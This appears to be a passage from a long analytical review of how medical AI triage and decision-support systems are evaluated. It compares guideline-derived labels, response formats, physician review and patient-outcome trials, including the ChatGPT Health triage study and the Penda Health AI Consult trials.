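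The asthma label shows how this could happen. The patient is 36 and has been wheezing for 12 hours, with only partial relief from four uses of a rescue inhaler. In the version with measurements, blood oxygen is 93% to 94%, peak flow (how fast the patient can breathe out) is 62% of their best, and carbon dioxide is slightly raised. These three findings are the supplement's justification for the emergency label, and together they suggest that the patient's breathing may soon fail.

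The symptoms-only version contains none of the three findings but has the same label. ChatGPT Health under-triaged it in 15 of 16 responses, compared with 13 of 16 when the measurements were included. Physicians who had read the same justification could easily agree on D for both versions. A doctor who saw only the symptoms might want the patient seen within a few hours, but the scale has no level between "now" and "within 24 to 48 hours".

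### The re-run in four formats

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the 60 vignettes to six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used only the basic variant of each vignette, in which the patient is a white man and there is no added remark or obstacle to care.

The original prompt tells the model to use only the information in the message, choose one letter, state its confidence and ask no questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues compared this format with three others. In the first, they removed these instructions but kept the original wording. In the second, they rewrote the case as an ordinary patient's message. The model answered in free text in both, and two language models converted the answers into letters. In the third, the model read the patient's message but had to reply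 with a single letter.

The table shows how many responses sent the patient to the emergency department. Two numbers in a cell mean that the two judges disagreed.

| Vignette | Original format | Original wording, free text | Patient's message, free text | Patient's message, one letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with tests | 12 of 12 | 6 of 6 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 of 12 | 1 or 5 of 6 | 3 or 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
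| Asthma, with measurements | 12 of 12 | 5 or 6 of 6 | 7 or 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 of 12 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| **Emergency under-triage** | **17%** | **35%** | **50%** | **21%** |
| **Accuracy on all 60 vignettes** | **82%** | **81%** | **79%** | **84%** |

The format changed overall accuracy by only a few points, but emergency under-triage ranged from 17% to 50%. All the free-text answers that counted as under-triage received a C. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones (the acids involved) immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not check them.

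No letter on the scale matches that advice. The judges were instructed to score the main recommendation and ignore advice on what to do if things turned out worse, so they often chose C. When the models had to choose a letter themselves, they chose D every time. The judges also disagreed with each other. For the same ketoacidosis case in its original wording, one judge counted one of the six free-text answers as recommending emergency care, and the other counted five.

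Free text can also raise the score. In the same paper, Fraile Navarro and colleagues report an earlier experiment with an asthma scenario of their own. Three of the five models chose the letter for emergency care in 0% to 24% of attempts but recommended emergency care in every free-text answer. The other two, both Claude models, recommended it every time in both formats. The effect of format therefore depends on the case and the model, so evaluators cannot apply one standard correction for it.

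Fraile Navarro and colleagues argue that the measured rate changes but the clinical content of the advice does not. Their design cannot establish this, as they partly concede, because the models wrote a new answer in each format. A model that has to choose one letter may give more cautious advice, not just the same advice in another form.

A keyword search found that about 60% of the free-text answers to patients' messages made emergency care depend on information the model didn't have, and 37% asked the patient a question. Medical Economics and eWeek's *Would ChatGPT Health Recognize Your Medical Emergency?* report that an OpenAI spokesperson had objected to the original study on related grounds, arguing that people use ChatGPT Health in conversations, where they can add information after the first message. This is a fair criticism of what the test measures, but neither study let the conversation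 continue, so neither can show whether the patient's next message would have led to better advice.

### A physician who disagreed with the labels

Fraile Navarro and colleagues also had a physician on their team label 24 model answers without seeing the judges' verdicts. They deliberately included many answers on which the judges had disagreed. In 15 cases, the physician's label was outside the benchmark's acceptable range or differed from both judges' verdicts. For these cases, the team asked the physician separately what the model had recommended and what the physician would have recommended.

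On the first question, the physician agreed with at least one judge in all 15 cases. On the second, the physician's own recommendation fell within the benchmark's range in only 6. Much of the apparent disagreement with the judges was therefore disagreement with the answer key. The physician also did not think the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department immediately.

Six out of 15 is not an estimate of how many labels are wrong overall, because the team reviewed these cases after the physician had already disagreed with something. The physician's first label was within the range in the other eight or nine cases, about 60% of the sample, which contained an unusual number of hard cases. The result also depends on the opinion of one physician, who co-wrote a paper criticising the benchmark. A fairer check would have several emergency doctors label all 60 vignettes without seeing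 the guideline file or any model answers.

The re-run has other limits as a test of the 52% figure. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health because it was unavailable in their region. According to Ramaswamy and colleagues' log, the product ran on GPT-5 mini, and the six models in the re-run may be stronger.

The re-run's 17% is also not directly comparable with the original 52%, because the 52% includes all 16 variants. ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the four basic emergency vignettes, or 25%. The variants can greatly change some models' results, and a re-run limited to the basic variant would miss this. In a smaller test with the original prompts, Claude Opus 4.6 sent the ketoacidosis patient to the emergency department in all eight variants without a remark from a friend or relative, but in only one of the eight with such a remark.

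### The case for the original study

Ramaswamy had already answered some of these objections during peer review. One reviewer suggested letting the model answer freely and converting its answers to triage levels afterwards. Ramaswamy replied that a fixed set of letters makes the results reproducible and leaves less room for interpretation. The re-run supports this, because its two judges disagreed on 11.5% of the free-text answers to patients' messages. Ramaswamy also acknowledges in the published study that the fixed-letter format rules out hedged advice.

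Ramaswamy also argued that the error rates were probably a lower bound, because real patients give less complete and less organised information than the vignettes do. That is plausible, but real patients can also answer follow-up questions. When the six models still had to choose a letter, their accuracy was slightly higher on vignettes rewritten as patients' messages (84%) than on the originals (82%).

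The best evidence of a real failure is the asthma case with measurements. ChatGPT Health identified the raised carbon dioxide as an early warning sign but then played it down, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences. It under-triaged this case in 13 of 16 responses. In the re-run, all six models recommended the emergency department for the basic version of the case on both attempts in the original format. This agreement does not prove the label right, since the models could all be too cautious in the same way, but it shows that the test format did not prevent a model from giving the expected answer.

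ChatGPT Health under-triaged the patient in 18 of 48 responses (38%) if the count leaves out only the version of the asthma case that gives symptoms alone, where the label is most doubtful. That rate is still high for two conditions that can be fatal, though it comes from three vignettes.

Some of the study's other findings do not depend on the labels, because they compare ChatGPT Health's responses with each other. In the vignettes with an acceptable range, a remark from someone else raised the share of responses with a changed recommendation from 3.3% to 13.3%. In one case, a patient had thought about taking an overdose of pills. ChatGPT Health displayed a link to a crisis line in all 16 responses when the message described only symptoms, but in none of 16 when it also included normal test results. Normal blood tests do not make suicidal thoughts less dangerous, so this inconsistency is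 a fault whichever triage level is correct.

### Acceptable ranges in two other triage studies

Accepting adjacent answers can raise a score considerably without changing which model ranks first. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested three chatbots on 150 questions about breathing problems and lung disease. A panel of five clinicians set the labels, using guidelines where they applied and its own consensus elsewhere. The panel fixed the acceptable ranges before anyone collected the answers, so nobody could widen a range to fit a model's answer.

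| Model | Exact match | Exact or acceptable | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 77.3% | 88.7% | 4.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 70.7% | 82.0% | 9.3% |
| Grok 4.1 | 63.3% | 75.3% | 13.3% |

The ranges added 11 to 12 points to each model's score, and the gaps between the models hardly changed. Xiao and colleagues also used five levels of urgency, including "same-day assessment", which the ChatGPT Health study lacked. But they removed ten questions for which the panel could not reach a stable answer, so the test leaves out some of the cases where clinicians disagree most.

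The published numbers for the 50 most urgent questions do not add up. ChatGPT-5.5 gave an acceptable recommendation for 42 of them and under-triaged four. The other four cannot be over-triage, because these questions already had the highest level of urgency. At most two of them can be answers without a recommendation, because the model gave only two such answers in the entire first round. That leaves at least two answers unaccounted for, so the reported under-triage rate of 8% could be too low.

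Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) included many more emergencies in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*. They tested 15 chatbots on 112 psychiatric vignettes, 28 of them emergencies. GPT-5.4 wrote each vignette to fit a level of urgency chosen in advance, and a psychiatrist checked them all. The chatbots under-triaged the emergency in 23 of 415 responses, or 5.5% (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%, allowing for repeated use of the same cases and chatbots). Two models, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B, made 14 of the 23 errors, and seven models made none.

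Weilnhammer and colleagues also had 50 clinicians rate the vignettes. The clinicians received definitions of the four levels but no guideline file, and their kappa was 0.50. This figure is not directly comparable to the 0.90 in the ChatGPT Health study, since psychiatric urgency may be harder to judge. The clinicians also spent less than two minutes on each vignette, and only one was recorded as a psychiatrist. Still, the result suggests that agreement can be much lower when clinicians do not work from the same file.

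The clinicians often considered a case more urgent than its original label. Where they clearly agreed on a level, scoring the chatbots against that level instead of the original label raised average accuracy by 10.8 points. Over-triage fell from 36.1% to 23.1%, so some of the chatbots' apparent excess caution was due to the original labels. But emergency under-triage was 8.1% across all the cases that the clinicians clearly rated as emergencies, higher than the original 5.5%.

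Free text did not increase under-triage in this study. When the chatbots gave a one-sentence recommendation without seeing the four levels, they recognised 96.2% of emergencies, compared with 94.4% when they had to choose a level. One possible reason is that Weilnhammer and colleagues' judge scored the most urgent action in the answer, whereas the judges in Fraile Navarro and colleagues' study scored the main recommendation. Advice to be seen today, and to go to the emergency department if a reading is high, could count as D under the first rule and C under the second. Evaluators who score free text should therefore publish their rule for conditional advice and check whether the other rule would change the result.

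Where the clinicians' ratings were split between C and D, Weilnhammer and colleagues accepted either answer, and every chatbot scored 100%. In the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, ChatGPT Health scored 99.5% on the "C or D" vignettes, although it chose the less urgent option 73% of the time. The psychiatric chatbots generally erred towards more urgent care. Accepting both answers gives a cautious model and a lax one almost the same score, so evaluators need to report which answer each model chose, as Ramaswamy and colleagues did.

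## Do guideline-derived labels agree with each other and with patient outcomes?

Labels derived from one guideline may differ from labels derived from another, and neither set may predict how patients fare. In *Appropriateness of Lumbar Spine Magnetic Resonance Imaging Requests*, Kara, Turgut and Kızılay (2026) tested both possibilities on the same 147 consecutive requests for lower-back MRI scans from one Turkish hospital's neurosurgery clinic. Guidelines advise against routine early scans for back pain because most episodes settle without treatment and serious causes are rare.

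### Three guidelines on back scans

Kara and colleagues wrote one yes-or-no rule each for the American College of Radiology (ACR), the American College of Physicians (ACP) and Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE). Under all three rules, a scan is appropriate if the patient has a "red flag" from the same list: cancer, infection, major injury, a weakened immune system, muscle weakness, or suspected pressure on the nerves at the base of the spine. The rules differ in what else justifies a scan.

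Two language models, Claude and ChatGPT, also judged each request from the same recorded facts, but were not told to follow any one guideline. In the table, "treated" means the patient had surgery or a procedure such as an injection after the scan.

| Judge | What justifies a scan, apart from a red flag | Treated after an appropriate scan | Treated after an inappropriate scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACR rule | Six weeks of treatment without surgery have failed, or the doctor is considering surgery or a procedure | 34 of 50 (68%) | 15 of 97 (15%) |
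| NICE rule | The doctor is considering surgery or a procedure | 33 of 41 (80%) | 16 of 106 (15%) |
| ACP rule | Nerve-related leg symptoms have outlasted six weeks of treatment, and the patient is a candidate for surgery or a spinal injection | 33 of 50 (66%) | 16 of 97 (16%) |
| Claude | Its own judgement | 33 of 52 (63%) | 16 of 95 (17%) |
| ChatGPT | Its own judgement | 36 of 62 (58%) | 13 of 85 (15%) |

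The three rules gave the same answer for 136 of the 147 requests, and kappa between pairs of rules ranged from 0.86 to 0.94. Some of this agreement was inevitable because anything that justifies a scan under the NICE rule also justifies one under the ACR rule, so the two could differ only on patients whose earlier treatment had failed. Kara and colleagues reduced graded recommendations to yes or no, and they accept that this may have shifted the results in either direction. The kappas therefore measure agreement between three simplified rules written by one team, and separate teams working from the same guidelines might well agree less.

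For the ACP rule, too, readers need both the description and the code. As written, the rule requires that a patient either have a red flag or be a candidate for surgery or injection. Nine of the patients who passed it had no red flag, and their doctors were not considering surgery or a procedure, so the program must have defined "candidate" in some other way.

Claude's kappa with the three rules ranged from 0.77 to 0.91, and ChatGPT's from 0.69 to 0.77. These are high, but the models received a completed form containing the facts the rules use, so they did not have to find them in a patient's notes. When Kara and colleagues ran Claude again a month later, its kappa with its own earlier answers was 0.82 to 0.88. Its 0.91 with the ACR rule is therefore about as high as can be expected given its consistency.

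### Why later surgery is a weak outcome

Patients were about four to five times as likely to have surgery or a procedure after an appropriate scan as after an inappropriate one. Most of this difference comes from a single criterion, whether doctors were considering surgery or a procedure before the scan, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that the guidelines pick out the right patients. Doctors were considering one for 36 patients, and the odds ratio that Kara and colleagues report implies that 30 of them went on to have one, compared with 19 of the other 111.

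Whether the doctor was already considering surgery or a procedure strongly affects how well the rules predict treatment. J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) was 0.59 for the NICE rule, 0.53 for the ACR rule and 0.50 for the ACP rule. A rule using only that criterion would have a J of 0.55. When Kara and colleagues removed the criterion, J fell to 0.31 for the ACR rule and 0.10 for the NICE rule. Only eight patients had a red flag, so the NICE rule had little other basis for distinguishing between patients.

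The criterion makes clinical sense, because a scan has little point if no result would change the treatment. But it makes later surgery a poor test of the rule. Doctors in the same clinic probably formed the intention and then acted on it. If they operate too readily, their unnecessary operations will count as successes under both the rule and the outcome.

The outcome also misses some of the value of a scan. A patient whose scan rules out a tumour and who continues with physiotherapy counts as "unchanged". Conversely, seven patients with mainly back pain had injections after their scans, although four of them had already responded to simpler treatment. Kara and colleagues call the outcome a practical substitute and warn against treating it as a gold standard for patient benefit. The study did not measure pain or disability after treatment.

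They also looked for a better rule and found one with four criteria and a J of 0.64. Its advantage over the NICE rule could be due to chance (95% confidence interval for the difference −0.07 to 0.17), and they tested it on the same patients they had used to build it. The rule also includes the doctor's intention, and without that its J is 0.40.

### Three definitions of severe diabetes

Guidelines and published scores can disagree much more when they are used to grade the severity of a disease. Del Castillo Suero, Vermillet and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Large Language Model Orchestrated Severity Assessment of Clinical Records (MOSAIC)*, applied three published definitions of diabetes severity to 4,886 patient records generated by a simulator called Synthea. The deaths in the records were also simulated, so the results show how the definitions behave on artificial data but cannot show which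 one suits real patients.

Each definition sorted the patients into four tiers: baseline, mild, moderate and critical. The Young definition counts complications, DiSSCo adds up weighted points, and the Cooper definition is based on particular warning signs. A patient whose only complication is a foot ulcer is critical under Cooper but mild under DiSSCo. A patient whose only other condition is high blood pressure is mild under DiSSCo and baseline under the other two.

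Weighted kappa was 0.82 between Young and Cooper, 0.59 between Young and DiSSCo, and 0.43 between Cooper and DiSSCo. Some of the disagreement came from the cut-offs the researchers chose to convert continuous scores into tiers, and other cut-offs would have produced different kappas. With the chosen cut-offs, the critical tier included 4% of people under Young, 18% under Cooper, and none under DiSSCo.

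Young and Cooper agreed with each other most closely, but they did not predict the simulated deaths best. Under Young, the death rate was highest in the mild tier, at about three times the baseline rate. Under Cooper, critical patients died at almost the same rate as baseline patients. The death rate rose steadily from tier to tier only under DiSSCo, which agreed least with the other two. Two sets of labels can therefore agree closely even when both predict deaths poorly.

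Whether labels agree with outcomes depends on which outcome is measured. Del Castillo Suero and colleagues also had language models sort the patients into tiers, and deaths were generally more common in the higher tiers. New complications followed the opposite pattern. Within five years, 71% of baseline patients developed one, compared with 31% of critical patients. The sickest patients already had most of the complications that could count as new. An evaluator who looked only at new complications would conclude that the tiers were in reverse order, and the same could happen with real records.

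The models used a rubric that other language models had written from three documents, including a guideline on diabetes in children. The researchers also turned this rubric into an ordinary program. The two models that assessed each patient agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.95) but much less with the program (kappa 0.43). The program put 68% of patients in the baseline tier, while the models put 24% there.

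Del Castillo Suero and colleagues conclude that the models picked up clinical signals that fixed rules miss. They may be right, but the models may also have misapplied the rubric, or the program may have handled some criteria badly. The simulated deaths do not show which explanation is correct. Half of the 76 patients in the program's critical tier died, while the 709 patients in the models' critical tier survived about as well as those in the moderate tier. However, the models' baseline group had slightly better survival than the program's. Clinicians would have to review the disputed records to determine whether the models or the program applied the rubric correctly.

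### Head injuries checked against the scan

A test result can show whether departing from a rule was a good decision. *Evaluation of ChatGPT-5 for CT Imaging* (Lampros, Romeo and colleagues, 2026) studied 127 adults with mild head injuries at a Greek hospital. All of them met the Canadian CT Head Rule, a checklist for deciding who needs a brain scan, so the guideline-derived label for every patient would be "scan".

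ChatGPT-5.1 recommended a scan for 115 of the 127 patients, which would give it a guideline score of 91%, with 12 errors. The CT scans showed injuries in five of those 12 patients and none in the other seven. Scoring against the guideline treats all 12 answers as the same mistake, although only five could have left an injury undetected. The seven answers that the scans supported are weak evidence of skill, because ChatGPT advised against scanning 13% of the uninjured patients and 7% of the injured ones, a difference that could easily be chance.

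Lampros and colleagues then asked the model to predict whether each patient had an injury. When prompted for an emergency doctor's judgement, it detected 47% of the injuries. When prompted to apply rules and predefined criteria to the same facts, it detected 92% but cleared only 22% of the uninjured patients. Consultants detected 71% and cleared 67%. With the emergency doctor prompt, the model was right for 54% of all patients, slightly worse than the 57% it would have achieved by answering "injured" every time.

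CT is a much more reliable reference than later surgery because the scan result does not depend on what the doctor had planned, but it is still not a patient outcome. Lampros and colleagues counted any bleeding or skull fracture as an injury, whether or not it needed treatment, and they recommend that future studies count only clinically significant injuries. The study also included no patients who would have gone home without a scan under the rule, so it cannot show whether the model would detect injuries that the rule misses.

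### The argument for judging models by treatment outcomes

Kaul and Khurshid want evaluators to go further and judge medical AI by whether patients get better. They compare the field with medicine in the 1990s, when researchers were trying to stop decisions from being based on the opinions of individual experts. Those researchers also wanted treatments judged by results such as fewer deaths from heart disease, instead of by intermediate measures such as the concentration of a substance in the blood. Kaul and Khurshid argue that medical AI now relies on both individual expert opinion and intermediate measures.

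Kaul and Khurshid argue in part that if guidelines and expert opinion define the right answer, a model would lose marks for making better treatment decisions than the experts. They want AI eventually to help write guidelines, and a benchmark that rewards agreement with existing guidelines cannot measure whether a model is ready to do that.

They also argue that better intermediate results do not always help patients. Randomised trials found that screening for breast and prostate cancer was less worthwhile than doctors had expected. Similarly, an image-recognition system that finds more growths during a colonoscopy will score higher for detection, but some of those growths would never have caused harm, and removing them carries risks.

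Kaul and Khurshid prefer randomised experiments as a reference, and suggest asking models to predict the results of completed trials. This would test knowledge of treatment effects without putting patients at risk, but they acknowledge that a model may have been trained on the published results. Outcome labels can also be poorly constructed. They criticise one existing collection of trial results for counting a trial as negative when it recruited too few patients, and another for inferring missing results from stock prices.

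They consider the objection that any medical AI in actual use has to conform to guidelines and professional consensus. They reply that medical evidence is full of uncertainty and controversy, which AI should help to resolve. That is a reasonable long-term aim, but a hospital choosing a system now also needs to know whether the system follows accepted care, which outcome data alone will not show.

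### Why outcomes are hard to turn into labels

The most serious problem with outcomes from ordinary patient records is confounding, which arises when doctors choose treatments for reasons that also affect the result. Suppose a drug lowers the death rate from 40% to 30% in severe cases and from 10% to 5% in mild ones. Doctors give it to 80 of 100 severe patients and 20 of 100 mild ones. On average, 25 of the 100 treated patients will die, compared with 16 of the 100 untreated patients. An evaluator who based a label on these totals would mark the drug as harmful, although it helps both groups. The evaluator can correct for severity if the records contain it, but doctors often act on information that they don't record.

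Records also don't show what would have happened if the doctor had chosen differently, as in the earlier case of the woman with anaemia. Randomised trials solve this problem for groups of patients but not for individuals. A trial can show that a drug saves five patients in every 100, but not which five. Kaul and Khurshid accept this limit and suggest using trial data on individual patients to learn more about subgroups. Clinicians also never see how their patients would have done on another treatment, which is one reason Kaul and Khurshid distrust clinical opinion about treatment.

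Outcomes also take time to appear, and serious harms may be too rare to measure in a study of realistic size. A trial at Penda Health, a group of primary care clinics in Kenya, had both problems.

### Trials in clinics: errors rated by clinicians

Penda Health built AI Consult, which checks a clinician's notes during a visit. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a minor concern and red for a critical one. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) evaluated it in routine use. OpenAI, Penda's partner in the research, reports that across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, clinicians who had the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

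Reviewers judged those visits from the written records. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* that such a review cannot include anything the clinician missed or chose not to record.

A later randomised trial also found better ratings. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, which by then used GPT-4o. Clinical officers are practitioners with a three-year diploma who provide much of Kenya's primary care. Experts used the notes from 2,000 visits to rate the diagnosis and treatment plan. For both, the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high with AI Consult.

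Some of that improvement may be in the notes rather than the care, because officers could copy the system's suggestions into them. Agweyu and colleagues' other measures give this explanation some support. Among patients with a fever, 42% in the AI Consult group received the correct antibiotic treatment (including no antibiotics when none were needed), compared with 46% in the other group, a difference that chance could easily explain. The trial also found no clear difference in diagnosing high blood pressure or child malnutrition.

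The experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated 92% of the advice as safe and appropriate and 4% as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases and partly in another 57%, so good advice often had a limited effect on the visit.

Abaluck and colleagues tested whether reviewers' ratings depend on having seen the patient. At two clinics in Nigeria, community health workers wrote a care plan for each patient, received comments from a language model, and could then revise the plan. A physician at the clinic examined and treated the same patient, then rated both plans without knowing which was which. For 59 patients, academic physicians who had only the written notes also rated both plans.

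The academic physicians found at least one error in 63% of the original plans, and the model's comments reduced this by 16 percentage points. The on-site physicians, who had examined the same 59 patients, found a reduction of only 4 points, which could be due to chance. Across all 450 patients whose plans the on-site physicians rated, the reduction was 1 point. The health workers reported that the model had helped them provide better care in 95% of visits.

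Much of the difference between the two groups of physicians came from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, whom the model often suggested treating. The academic physicians gave more credit for these suggestions. They had more training and may have been right about the long-term benefit, but the on-site physicians may have known that a patient had come about something else or was unlikely to keep taking the tablets. The 59 patients were not typical, because the researchers chose cases with serious errors or large changes between plans. Abaluck and colleagues warn that comparison with guidelines or a review of the notes can give very different results from laboratory tests or the judgement of a doctor who has seen the patient.

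Their laboratory tests partly avoid the problem of the untaken choice. Researchers offered tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to eligible patients with relevant symptoms, whether or not the health worker had asked for one, so they could check a plan against a result that did not depend on it. The model's comments led health workers to add 27 anaemia tests and 15 urinary infection tests, with one positive result in each group, and to remove 30 malaria tests that would have been negative and one that would have been positive. The share of treatment decisions that did not fit the test results stayed at about 7%. The study has no patient outcomes because the health workers' plans were never carried out.

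### Trials in clinics: what happened to patients

The main outcome in the Kenyan trial was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with the same symptoms, needed emergency or more specialised care, or had a harmful event. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officer had AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officer did not. After Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult (95% confidence interval, 45% lower to 8% higher).

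The raw and adjusted results thus have opposite directions, and neither is clear evidence of an effect. The adjustment probably reverses the direction because the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI Consult group and 9% of those in the other group. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest.

Even treatment failure depends partly on clinical opinion, because it included missed diagnoses and inappropriate prescriptions, and family physicians decided which reported events qualified. The physicians did not know which group each patient was in, so their opinions should not have favoured either group. Deaths and hospital admissions are less open to interpretation, but only 14 patients in the AI Consult group and 17 in the other group died or were admitted. An analysis done for the trial suggested that detecting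 a modest difference in such rare events would require more than 100,000 patients.

NIHR Birmingham BRC, a research centre involved in the trial, gave the ratings more prominence than patient outcomes in its news item, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). It put the better decisions in the headline and stated in the opening sentence that short-term patient outcomes did not change significantly.

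Two weeks may also be too short to see some benefits. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a Kenyan clinical officer who credits AI Consult with helping her detect an infant's heart defect. She says she would otherwise have sent the child home, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis. Without the referral, the child might have had no obvious trouble for the next 14 days, and the visit would have counted as a success. We can't tell from one case how often the tool helps, but a longer trial could count the late consequences of missed diagnoses.

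Longer trials would add to the delay. The Kenyan trial enrolled its last patient in July 2025, and the results appeared in June 2026. Agweyu and colleagues expect newer models to perform better and describe their result as a benchmark for its time. They also cite two other randomised trials of medical chatbots published in 2026. But the question arises again with each new model, and a guideline-based test can provide a more limited answer within days.
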